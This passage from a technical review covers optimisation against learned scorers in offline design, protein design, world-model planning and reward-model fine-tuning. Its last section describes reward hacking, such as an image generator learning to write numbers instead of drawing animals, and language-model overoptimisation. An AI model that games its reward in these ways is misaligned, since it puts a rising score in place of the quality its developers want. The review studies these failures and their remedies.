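so that each step follows ∇s + λ∇c. The critic resembles a GAN discriminator, but it returns an unbounded number instead of a probability, which avoids the saturation that can leave a generator without a gradient. The researchers retrain it during the search, as new proposals appear.

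The method also recalculates λ as the search proceeds. In Yao and colleagues' tests, no fixed value of λ worked best on all eight tasks.

Adding the critic improved gradient ascent's average rank from 9.0 to 7.4 when each method proposed one design, and from 11.0 to 7.6 when each proposed 128. The effect varied a lot between tasks. On Branin, the single design improved from −245 to −2.9, better than anything in the table. On eight-letter DNA, where plain ascent already did very well, the best of 128 designs fell from 0.977 to 0.722.

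In one of their tasks, the scorer's errors were larger for kinds of molecules that were rare in the data. The task was to find water-repelling molecules, with a penalty for rings of atoms. Only 6.7% of the molecules in the table contain a carbon ring, and 2.7% contain at least two. The scorer's typical error was 4.6 over all molecules, 16.5 for those with a ring and 25.5 for those with two or more. An unconstrained search proposed a molecule with two rings, which scored poorly on the true objective. With the critic, the search proposed a long chain without rings that had a value of 22.1, compared with 11.3 for the best molecule in the table. Both searches used Bayesian optimisation, a black-box method that uses earlier results to choose which inputs to try next.

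Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, work on the input gradient directly. The table contains no gradients, but it does contain pairs of designs, and the difference between their values is what the true gradient adds up to along the line from one to the other:

q(x′) − q(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇q(x + t(x′ − x)) · (x′ − x) dt

Training adjusts the scorer so that its own gradient adds up to the same difference. This ignores any constant error in the scores, which is fine because adding 5 to every score doesn't affect gradient ascent. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* uses the same loss and begins training on artificial functions.

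Gradient matching constrains only the average slope along lines between known designs. If every known design has x₂ = 0, then x′ − x has no component in the x₂ direction, so the slope in x₂ can again take any value. The method should help most when the good designs lie between or just beyond the known ones.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search*, assume that the gradient will be wrong and train a second network to correct it. Ordinary ascent multiplies the whole gradient by one step size. The second network takes the current design as input and sets a separate step size for each part of it. These step sizes can be zero or negative, so the network can cancel or reverse misleading entries in the gradient. It is trained on random sequences of good designs from the table and rewarded when the true value rises from one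 design to the next. Like the scorer, it has no training examples from outside the table.

### Where does the scorer have to be accurate?

All these methods try to get useful answers from a scorer that is wrong on most inputs. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, from September 2026, examines how accurate the scorer must be for optimisation to work, and on which inputs.

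A model that predicts a function accurately on average may not be enough to optimise it. The paper cites a proof by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima, with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions well on average from a reasonable number of samples, and an optimiser with full access to them can minimise them easily. But no algorithm that has only the samples can guarantee a value much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, because the samples show almost everything about the function except the few details that determine where its minimum is.

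The paper proposes that the scorer needs to be accurate only at the inputs the optimiser visits while following it. Accuracy everywhere would also be enough, but it is unrealistic. At the visited inputs, a method that compares scores needs accurate scores, and a gradient method needs accurate gradients.

The paper proves that this is sufficient in three settings. Two concern choosing a subset of items, by a greedy algorithm or by local search. The third is gradient descent on a convex function. If the scorer's gradient is within ζ of the true gradient at every input visited, then after T steps the result is within

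(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the true minimum. Here D is the width of the permitted region and G is the greatest steepness of the true function. With D = G = 1, ζ = 0.1 and 100 steps, this is 0.11 + 0.1 = 0.21. Taking more steps shrinks the first part towards zero, but the second part stays at 0.1. Further optimisation can't make up for a wrong gradient.

The one-dimensional example fails this condition as soon as the search passes x = 1, where the scorer's slope is wrong by 2. Conservative Objective Models correctly targets the optimiser's path when it changes the scorer, but it has no measurements there to make the gradient accurate, so it can only lower the predicted scores along that path.

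Nobody can check the condition in practice, because that would require measurements along the path. The paper says its theorems motivate its new method but do not formally guarantee that it works. The method builds artificial search paths from designs already in the table. Each path starts at a poor design and repeatedly jumps to a nearby one that is better than, or about as good as, the best so far. The method favours jumps in the direction of the scorer's gradient, but less strongly when several scorers disagree about a design. A diffusion model then learns from the more successful paths and generates new paths intended to exceed the best known value.

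The gradient here helps choose between real designs, whose values are known, so a bad gradient can't by itself move a training path away from the data. The diffusion model generates the new designs, and the scorer helps select the final 128.

The paper compares 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. The ranks in the table are averages over all five, and lower is better.

| Method | Ant body | Superconductors | DNA, 8 letters | Average rank |
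|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the table | 0.565 | 0.400 | 0.439 | – |
| Plain ascent | 0.273 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 12.0 |
| Conservative Objective Models | 0.916 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 10.3 |
| Gradient matching | 0.933 | 0.504 | 0.824 | 8.7 |
| Learned step sizes | 0.715 | 0.444 | 0.889 | 14.6 |
| Source critic with Bayesian optimisation | 0.038 | 0.374 | 0.926 | 21.1 |
| Learned search paths | 0.958 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 3.1 |

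Plain gradient ascent ranks in the middle of the methods compared, ahead of several designed to replace it. It does poorly mainly on the robot tasks. The new method is the only one in the table that does well in all three columns, including on superconductors, where caution had hurt performance.

These rankings depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The source critic with Bayesian optimisation ranked first of 16 methods in Yao and colleagues' tests but near the bottom here. Its results were nearly the same on the two tasks that both comparisons included (0.954 and 0.926 on DNA, and 0.72 both times on D'Kitty). The difference in rank comes from the other tasks, especially Ant, and from the competing methods. A laboratory with a new problem can't know in advance which benchmark task it resembles.

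### Proteins that AlphaFold2 rated highly

Protein design is a harder test because laboratories can make the designs. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, designed proteins in which several copies of one chain fit together in a ring. They started with a random sequence of amino acids. Their score combined AlphaFold2's confidence in the predicted structure with a measure of its symmetry. Within a few hundred steps, the search usually converged on a sequence that AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence would form a ring.

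The researchers chose 150 high-confidence designs and produced them in *E. coli* bacteria. Almost none of the proteins were soluble in significant amounts, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. None of the few slightly soluble proteins had both the right number of chains and the expected kind of structure.

The researchers then discarded the sequences but kept the designed backbones, the paths that the chains follow through space. They used ProteinMPNN, a network that proposes sequences for a given backbone, to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each backbone, and AlphaFold2 to check whether these would still fold as intended. Of the 96 new designs they tested, 71 gave high yields, with a median of 247 milligrams per litre. At least 21 assembled with the right number of chains. The team determined the crystal structures of seven, and these typically matched the designs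 to within 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom.

So the search had found good shapes but bad sequences. Wicky and colleagues speculated that it had overfitted to AlphaFold2 and produced the protein equivalent of fooling images. In support of this, a second structure predictor, RoseTTAFold2, gave low confidence scores to most of the original sequences but high scores to almost all of the new ones. Comparing the two predictors would have revealed the problem before any laboratory work.

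Another explanation, which may also be true, is that the score never measured solubility. AlphaFold2 learned from structures that scientists had determined, and they can rarely determine the structure of a protein they can't produce, so it had little opportunity to learn which sequences are insoluble. The new sequences may have worked because ProteinMPNN had learned what real sequences look like, or because choosing among a few dozen candidates leaves less room for exploitation than a search of several hundred steps. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

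This experiment used a Monte Carlo search rather than gradients. The search makes random changes to the sequence, keeps those that improve the score, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't. Selecting for a high score was enough to exploit the scorer, as it was when evolutionary search produced fooling images. Avoiding gradients therefore doesn't make a scorer safe to optimise, although exploitation is slower without them.

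Nor does using a gradient guarantee failure. BindCraft, the system whose designs worked in 10% to 100% of laboratory tests depending on the target, backpropagates through AlphaFold2 to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. It surrounds the ascent with safeguards:

- During the ascent, it switches between several trained versions of AlphaFold2, so a sequence that exploits the errors of only one version gains little.
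- Afterwards, a version of ProteinMPNN trained on soluble proteins redesigns the sequence, except for the part that touches the target.
- A different version of AlphaFold2, which wasn't trained on complexes of several proteins, predicts the result again.
- Physics-based software rejects designs whose contact with the target looks implausible.

The success rates cover only the designs that make it through these steps, so they don't measure the quality of gradient ascent's raw output. Wicky and colleagues' results suggest that redesigning the sequence matters a great deal. But BindCraft keeps the amino acids that the ascent chose where the protein touches its target, and many of the resulting proteins bind. The gradient must therefore carry information about how proteins fit together, at least when other checks remove the worst errors.

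A structure predictor can also fail by not responding to changes that matter. In a test from June 2026, AlphaFold 3 predicted almost the same structure for a protein even after researchers mutated up to 40% of its amino acids. Arbitrary changes on this scale would often stop a real protein from folding. Related proteins in nature can differ that much and still fold alike, because evolution has removed the changes that ruin the fold.

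Unless its confidence terms fell, a score based on the predicted shape would be nearly flat across such changes, although the true objective is not. Even a tiny gain elsewhere in the score would then be enough to make an optimiser replace amino acids that hold the protein together. Redesigning the sequence with a separate network addresses this weakness directly, because the choice between sequences no longer depends on a structure predictor whose outputs for them are nearly the same.

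## What happens when a robot plans by gradient through a learned world model?

A robot that plans through a world model depends on a network's predictions, much as a protein designer depends on AlphaFold2. Planning is harder in one respect, because the world model runs repeatedly on its own output and an error in the first predicted state affects all the later ones.

### Gradients through a chain of predictions

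Most of the experiments described here use DINO-WM, a world model that works from camera images in simulated environments. An image network called DINOv2 turns each image into a list of numbers, the latent state z. The world model f makes its predictions in terms of these latent states:

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(ẑₜ, aₜ)

Gradient planning adjusts all the actions to reduce the plan's cost, which is the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal. The goal is the latent state of a picture.

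The first action affects the final state only through the states in between, so its gradient is a product with one factor for each later run of the model. Suppose the state is a single number and ẑₜ₊₁ = 1.1ẑₜ + aₜ. In a plan of 50 actions, changing the last action by 0.01 moves the final state by 0.01, but changing the first action by the same amount moves it by 0.01 × 1.1⁴⁹, or about 1.07. If the factor is 0.9 instead of 1.1, the first action hardly matters. Either way, it is hard to find one step size that suits every action.

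The cross-entropy method is a form of black-box search. With the settings that Agrawal and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Draw 300 lists of actions at random from a normal distribution.
2. Run the world model on each list and calculate the cost.
3. Keep the 30 lists with the lowest cost and fit a new normal distribution to them.
4. Repeat this 30 times and return the mean of the final distribution.

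Cross-entropy planning ran the world model through the whole plan 9,000 times, whereas gradient planning ran it 100 times forwards and 100 times backwards. Gradient planning took about a tenth of the time, but its plans were worse. In PointMaze, where a force pushes a ball through a maze, a single gradient plan reached the goal in 24% of trials, compared with 90% for a single cross-entropy plan.

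### Where the model and the simulator disagree

The model–simulator gap is the difference between what the world model predicts a list of actions will do and what those actions do in the simulator. Agrawal and colleagues tracked it over 50 PointMaze trajectories. It grew as gradient planning went on but stayed near zero under the cross-entropy method.

They offer two explanations for the failures of gradient planning. The search may lead the world model into states unlike those in its training data, where its errors build up from step to step. The cost function may also be so rough, or so flat in places, that gradient descent gets stuck. In support of the first explanation, they compared the model's average error on actions from the training data with its error on actions chosen by gradient planning. In PushT, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into a given position, the error was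 larger on the planned actions.

The cross-entropy method may be less prone to exploitation because it returns an average of many good lists, so an error that lowers the cost of only one list has little effect. But this protection is limited. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the method on several world models and executed its current plan in the simulator after every iteration. They counted the problems that an earlier plan had solved but the final plan failed.

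| World model | Task | Problems solved at some iteration | Share that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall (go through a door to another room) | 122 | 52% |
| LeWM | Reacher (move a two-jointed arm to a target) | 137 | 47% |
| LeWM | Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 152 | 16% |
| LeWM | PushT | 178 | 8% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | 46 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | 50 | 0% |

On Wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30 iterations. At iteration 10, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans was also present in their true costs. By iteration 20 this share fell to 44%, so the search was selecting mostly for the model's errors.

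The near-zero gap that Agrawal and colleagues found for the cross-entropy method is consistent with these results, because they measured it on PointMaze, where the method lost none of the problems it had solved. That gap clearly doesn't generalise to Wall. Longer searching may also explain why they got only a 32% success rate for single cross-entropy plans on Wall, when DINO-WM's developers had reported 74%. Agrawal and colleagues used 30 iterations, while the released procedure for Wall with replanning stops each search after 10.

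The predicted cost can't be used to tell which plans will fail, since on the Wall task it separated failing plans from working ones about as well as guessing. Tian and colleagues instead check whether a plan's actions fit its predicted states. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. If the planned actions have a different sum, the search adds a penalty to the cost.

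This check raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. It did not significantly improve results on tasks where the search rarely lost a solution, and on PointMaze the success rate fell from 100% to 92%.

### Two ways to retrain the world model

Agrawal and colleagues keep gradient planning but change the world model by training DINO-WM further in one of two ways.

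Online world modelling takes the start and end of a trajectory in the training data and uses gradient planning to find actions that lead from one to the other. It runs those actions in the simulator, records the states that actually follow, and adds the corrected trajectory to the training data. The model then learns what happens in the states the planner tends to reach. The method needs a simulator, which can be slow. On the Wall task, simulating 25 steps took 4.5 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the world model.

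Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator. It trains the weights θ to minimise

max |f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′|²

where z′ is the next state recorded in the data. The maximum is over all changes δ_z to the state and δ_a to the action within a set limit. The method approximates the worst change with a single step of the fast gradient sign method, and then trains the model to predict z′ despite that change. Searching for the worst change in two or three steps took longer and didn't consistently help.

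This kind of training makes the predictions less sensitive to small changes, which smooths the cost. But the training target is slightly wrong, because changing the action usually changes the resulting state slightly. Large changes to the visual state could sharply reduce success rates.

The table gives success rates in percent. In these tests the planner replans, meaning it carries out the first part of its plan, observes the new state and plans again.

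| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online retraining | Gradient, adversarial training | Cross-entropy, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

With adversarial training, gradient planning did at least as well on these four tasks as the cross-entropy method did with the original model. It also matched the cross-entropy method at pushing a rope into shape and came close at pushing a pile of small particles.

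This doesn't show that gradients find better plans, because the two planners used different world models. The paper's first version, from December 2025, also tested the cross-entropy method on the adversarially trained model. The cross-entropy method reached 98% on PointMaze, 92% on PushT and 94% on Wall, and gradient planning reached 94%, 92% and 94%. When both planners used the better model, the main advantage of gradient planning was speed.

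### Would more data be enough?

Agrawal and colleagues infer that training on data that covers more states and actions won't be enough to make gradient planning work. Their best evidence comes from PushT, where the success rate stayed at 76% after online retraining, even though the world model had become at least as accurate on the planner's actions as on the training data. This fits the earlier point that gradient descent needs accurate slopes, which accurate predictions don't guarantee.

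But coverage did help on PointMaze, where online retraining raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. The lack of improvement on the other two tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each success rate comes from 50 trials. If the trials are independent, the difference between two rates near 80% has a margin of error of about 16 points, so a real gain of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

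Adversarial training also used more data in the comparison, with 20,000 trajectories on PushT and 2,000 on PointMaze, while online retraining used 6,000 and 500. On Wall, both used 1,920 trajectories, but adversarial training went through them twice. Online retraining might have done better with more corrected trajectories or several rounds of planning and correction.

Whether online retraining or adversarial training works better depends on the optimiser. The results in the table use Adam. With plain gradient descent, the first version of the paper reports a success rate on Wall of 12% for the original model, 38% after online retraining and 14% after adversarial training. Online retraining was also slightly ahead on PointMaze, by 54% to 50%.

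The training data for Wall also contain an error. Tian and colleagues found that the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The world model learned both, and its error on held-out data looked normal. Further training on corrected positions raised the success rate of single cross-entropy plans from 39% to 82%, whereas the same training on the original positions had little effect. Agrawal and colleagues used the same dataset, so some of the failures they recorded on Wall may come from this error rather than from poor coverage.

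In their experiments, one modest round of retraining wasn't enough on two tasks, but much more data might be enough.

### Blocking the gradient through states

Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, leave the world model alone and change the planner. Their method, GRASP, starts with a guess at the whole path, including the states s₁, s₂ and so on between the start and the goal. An optimiser could then adjust both states and actions to reduce the mismatch

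Σₜ |f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁|²

with the first state fixed at the start and the last at the goal. Each term involves only one run of the model, so the long product of factors disappears and all the runs can happen at once. For linear models, Psenka and colleagues proved that the curvature of the ordinary planning cost can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, while the curvature of this mismatch stays below a fixed limit.

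Letting the optimiser change the states gives it a new way to exploit the model. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal and moved each one slightly along the gradient. The model then predicted that an action of zero would lead straight to the goal. An optimiser can therefore bring the mismatch close to zero with a physically impossible path.

In the linear image example, following the gradient was about √d times as effective as changing d input values at random. This suggests why states are more dangerous to optimise than actions. A 50-step plan in PushT has 100 action values, which gives a factor of 10, while one latent state in DINO-WM has 14 × 14 × 384 = 75,264 values, which gives a factor of 274. This is only a rough guide because world models aren't linear, but it fits the finding that black-box search over actions can exploit a model without any gradient.

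GRASP blocks the gradient through the states and keeps the gradient through the actions. It minimises

Σₜ |f(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁|² + γ Σₜ |f(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − g|²

where g is the goal and the bar means that the optimiser treats the state as a constant when it differentiates f. Without the second sum, the path would settle near wherever the current actions happen to lead. GRASP also adds random noise to the states at every step, which helps the path escape from bad solutions such as a straight line through a wall.

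Ignoring the state gradients has a price. An informal version of Psenka and colleagues' theorem is that no differentiable cost can have both of these properties for every world model:

- Its lowest points are exactly the paths that obey the model and reach the goal.
- Its gradient doesn't depend on how the model's predictions change with the state.

A path with two actions is enough to prove this. The first leads from the start to s₁, and the second from s₁ to the goal. By the chain rule, if the cost depends on the model's prediction for the second action, the cost's gradient with respect to s₁ includes the slope of that prediction. A cost with the second property therefore can't depend on this prediction. Two models can agree about the first action but disagree about which s₁ leads to the goal. The cost is the same for both, so it has the same lowest points, although the correct paths are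 different.

GRASP therefore takes 25 small steps of ordinary gradient planning after every 100 of its own steps, using the full gradient through the chain of predictions. On PushT with 40-step plans, the success rate was 59.0% with these steps and 1.6% without them. Letting the gradient flow through the states in the rest of the search lowered the success rate to 46.6%, so GRASP needs state gradients in the periodic steps but does worse with them elsewhere. Removing the noise lowered the success rate only to 54.8%.

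The next table shows success rates on PushT in percent, from 500 trials for each entry.

| Steps in the plan | Cross-entropy | Ordinary gradient | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| 30 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 75.2 |
| 40 | 61.4 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
| 50 | 30.2 | 37.6 | 43.4 |
| 60 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 26.2 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

The cross-entropy method was slightly ahead up to 40 steps, but both gradient methods overtook it at 50. GRASP was also faster on long plans. At 50 steps, its successful searches took a median of 15 seconds, compared with 76 for ordinary gradient planning and 96 for the cross-entropy method.

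Psenka and colleagues measured success under the learned world model, so these figures may include plans that would fail in the simulator. This matters because blocking the state gradients is meant to prevent exploitation. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) also tested ordinary gradient planning with DINO-WM on PushT goals 50 steps away, and only about 3% of single plans succeeded. The two tests used different settings, so exploitation may not explain the whole gap between 3% and 38%, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about the higher figure.

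### Straighter paths and shorter searches

A planner can go wrong even with a perfect world model if the distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress. Two places on opposite sides of a wall can have similar latent states although the route between them is long. To address this, Wang and colleagues penalise bends in the sequence of latent states along each recorded trajectory when they train the network that produces those states. This makes the distance between two states a better guide to the number of steps between them.

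Straightening should also make the cost easier to descend. Wang and colleagues proved this for a linear world model ẑₜ₊₁ = Aẑₜ + Baₜ, where ε measures how far A is from leaving the state unchanged. The ratio of the cost's largest curvature to its smallest non-zero curvature is at most

κ(B)² ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^(2(K − 1))

for K actions, where κ(B) measures how unevenly the actions affect the state. With κ(B) = 1 and K = 5, this limit is about 142 for ε = 0.3 and about 5 for ε = 0.1. The lower the ratio, the easier it is to find a step size that works in every direction.

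In a U-shaped version of PointMaze, straightening raised the success rate of single gradient plans from 44% to 94%. The cross-entropy method improved too, from 75% to 94%. On PushT the gains were smaller, from 70% to 77% for gradient planning and from 71% to 80% for the cross-entropy method, which took about ten times as long.

Another approach starts from a good plan and searches very little. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses a trained policy, a network that proposes actions directly, to suggest five short plans. It improves each with a single gradient step and carries out the first action of the best one. Taking only one step from a sensible plan gives the optimiser little opportunity to exploit errors in the learned score, which also includes a penalty where several networks disagree about future rewards. Each time step requires 15 evaluations of the world model, compared with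 9,216 for a standard sampling planner. Across 24 simulated control tasks, the method could outperform planning without gradients.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) uses gradients through the world model to train a second network that improves plans, so the robot doesn't have to follow those gradients itself when planning. On navigation, reaching and manipulation tasks, this network matched or beat existing planners while using a thousandth as many runs of the world model as the cross-entropy method. The network still learns from the world model's predictions, so errors in them can distort its training.

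## What happens when generative models are optimised against reward models?

A reward model can rate millions of pictures or answers during training, far more than people could. As the generative model learns to score higher, its outputs drift away from the reward model's training data. Superficial signs of quality come to dominate the scores of such outputs, according to Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Developers can pass the reward model's gradient into the generator, use it to guide a search over text, or train on the scores alone.

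### Three ways to raise the score

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over dozens of steps until a picture remains. Clark and colleagues' method, direct reward backpropagation, at first sent the reward model's gradient back through all these steps to the generator's weights. They then developed versions that need less computation because they go back through only the last few steps. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another method, ReFL, that passes the gradient through a single step, and notes that noise in the gradient makes such methods unstable. As in robot planning, each step the gradient passes through multiplies it by another factor.

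Text is made of discrete tokens, so the gradient can't be used to adjust it in small steps. Greedy Coordinate Gradient instead uses the gradient to suggest replacement tokens. A search can also use it to adjust a mixture of tokens at each position before choosing a single one, much as protein designers do with amino acids.

In reinforcement learning, the developer samples several outputs for the same prompt and adjusts the generator to make the high-scoring ones more likely. A popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives output i the weight

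Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its score and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes outputs with positive weights more likely and outputs with negative weights less likely. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count over 200 papers since mid-2025 on this approach for images, video, sound and other media.

Reinforcement learning never uses the input gradient, but on average it follows the same slopes. Suppose a generator has one weight θ and produces x = θ + σz, where z is standard normal noise. The gradient of its average score J is

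dJ/dθ = E[s′(x)] = E[s(x)(x − θ)/σ²]

where E means the average over the noise. The first expression averages the slopes of the score, as backpropagation does. The second uses only the scores. For s(x) = x², both come to 2θ. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, point out that the same holds for image generators: given the same random sampling process, the two methods estimate the same gradient.

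The scorer's errors still affect the direction of training under reinforcement learning. The gradient estimate is also noisier than with backpropagation, because random samples rarely move the input in the most effective of its many directions, so the generator usually needs more samples to reach the same score. Backpropagation needs more memory, because the computer must store or recompute every step the gradient passes through.

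### A score that rises while quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before higher scores stop indicating better answers. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators. As the language models were optimised against other reward models, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

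*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for the gold score under reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4. At a divergence of about 55 the gain has fallen to zero, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original model's.

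Larger reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The effect of more training data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

The 2024 paper found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The formula fitted much better than a quadratic in the KL divergence, but only about as well as a quadratic in d. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula, and extrapolating from the early part of a run is risky. The gold model is also a network, so any error it shares with the reward models would count as a real improvement in these experiments.

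Developers who can't measure the true objective need another way to decide when to stop optimising. Tighkhorshid and colleagues, who train image generators by reinforcement learning, found that their reward kept rising after image quality had stopped improving, so they used a separate measure of quality to decide how long to train.

### What goes wrong in pictures

Overoptimised image generators tend to produce oversaturated colours, visual noise and one repeated style. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) shows drastic artefacts in pictures from a generator fine-tuned directly on a differentiable reward, and these artefacts substantially raise the reward. Fine-tuning also made the generator worse at following instructions. With four steps per picture, its score on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position, fell from 0.73 to 0.62.

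Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train an image generator, rewarding it when a model that reads images detected the requested number of animals in a picture. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes semantic collapse, where the generated images no longer match the prompt, from diversity collapse, where they all look alike.

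Diversity collapse can happen even with a perfect reward model. If one picture has the highest score for a prompt, the generator with the highest average score produces that picture every time. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues on similar grounds that reward hacking follows from maximising the expected reward and not from defects in particular reward models. That argument explains the collapse well, but it doesn't explain why the repeated picture is so often garish or off the subject, which can only happen if the score is wrong.

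A KL penalty of strength β preserves some variety. With this penalty, the optimal model generates each picture with probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(s/β), where s is the picture's score. If two pictures start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

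### Is backpropagation worse than reinforcement learning?

Backpropagation raises the score faster than reinforcement learning, so it would look more harmful if the two were compared after the same number of training steps. Comparing them at the same score is fairer. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) did this with AlignProp, which uses backpropagation, and DDPO, the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues. At an aesthetic score of about 7, both produced pictures with much the same style, background and sunlight.

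This fits the argument that the two methods follow the same average gradient. But the comparison uses example pictures at one score, chosen to show a third method's advantages, so it can't rule out moderate differences. The sample pictures in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) likewise had to come from the last checkpoint before significant collapse for both kinds of training.

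Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trace the damage from backpropagation to sharp places in the score, where a tiny change to a picture makes a large difference. They measure sharpness as the average of

s(x) − min s(x + ε)

where the minimum is over all changes ε smaller than a radius ρ. They fine-tuned a generator against HPSv2, a reward model trained on human preferences between pictures, and tracked two other preference models as a check. The sharper the score became around the generator's pictures, the lower the other two models rated them, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. All these measurements come from a generator changing over the course of training, though, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated. The figures don't establish that sharpness causes the damage.

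Kim and Sim's remedy gives more direct evidence. They optimise the generator to raise the lowest score within the radius ρ instead of the score itself, so it no longer benefits from reaching a narrow peak. They approximate that lowest score by taking one step down the gradient, and they apply the same idea to the generator's weights. Each change reduced reward hacking, and the two together worked best.

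Taking the lowest score within distance ρ does not remove an error whose slope is constant over a wide region. For the earlier score x₁ + 0.3x₂, this lowers the score by 1.04ρ everywhere, so the gradient is still (1, 0.3) and still points off the data manifold.

### Restraining only the suspicious pictures

A KL penalty restrains good and bad changes alike. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies it only to pictures whose scores look untrustworthy. It compares the training reward with two other reward models, one for aesthetics and one for human preferences. If a picture beats 95% of its batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two, which average 35%, its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. Only the most uncertain 10% or so of pictures receive the penalty.

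GARDO's penalty measures the generator's distance from a reference model. GARDO also regularly replaces that reference model with the current generator, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later improvements, and gives more weight to good pictures that differ from others for the same prompt.

The next table shows results for a generator trained by reinforcement learning to score well on GenEval. PickScore and HPSv3 are preference models that were not used in training, and diversity is the average difference between images generated from the same prompt.

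| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the best GenEval result and avoided most of the damage, though both preference models still rated its pictures slightly below the original generator's. He et al. also report higher scores from an aesthetics model and from ImageReward, another preference model. These gains are weaker evidence because GARDO uses the same two models to decide which pictures to penalise.

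Some of the damage comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If four pictures score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last gets a weight of 1.73. It would get the same weight if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a meaningless difference in scores can affect training as much as a decisive one. Without a penalty, leaving out the division helped only a little, raising HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91.

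Keeping a generator close to the original model also limits improvement when the original can't do the task. He et al. trained generators on pictures of one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original generator got 1% right, GRPO with a strong KL penalty 9%, GRPO without one 28%, and GARDO 38%.

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents exploitation or only delays it. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that runs with and without the penalty looked similarly bad once they reached similar rewards. Generators trained on preference scores settled into recurring styles and colours, and those trained on GenEval dropped the background. Training on both kinds of reward gave richer scenes but only postponed the shortcuts, so the paper still recommends stopping early.

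He and colleagues' figures for a different training algorithm suggest that the penalty can do more than delay the problem. Without a penalty, GenEval reached 0.94 after 400 steps, but HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 5.66. With one, GenEval reached 0.90 after 1,200 steps, and HPSv3 rose to 10.04. Because the two GenEval results are so close, the gap in HPSv3 is hard to explain by timing alone. The penalty didn't prevent every kind of harm, however, as the penalised generator's diversity fell from 21.84 to 13.70.

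### Reward models that grade reasoning

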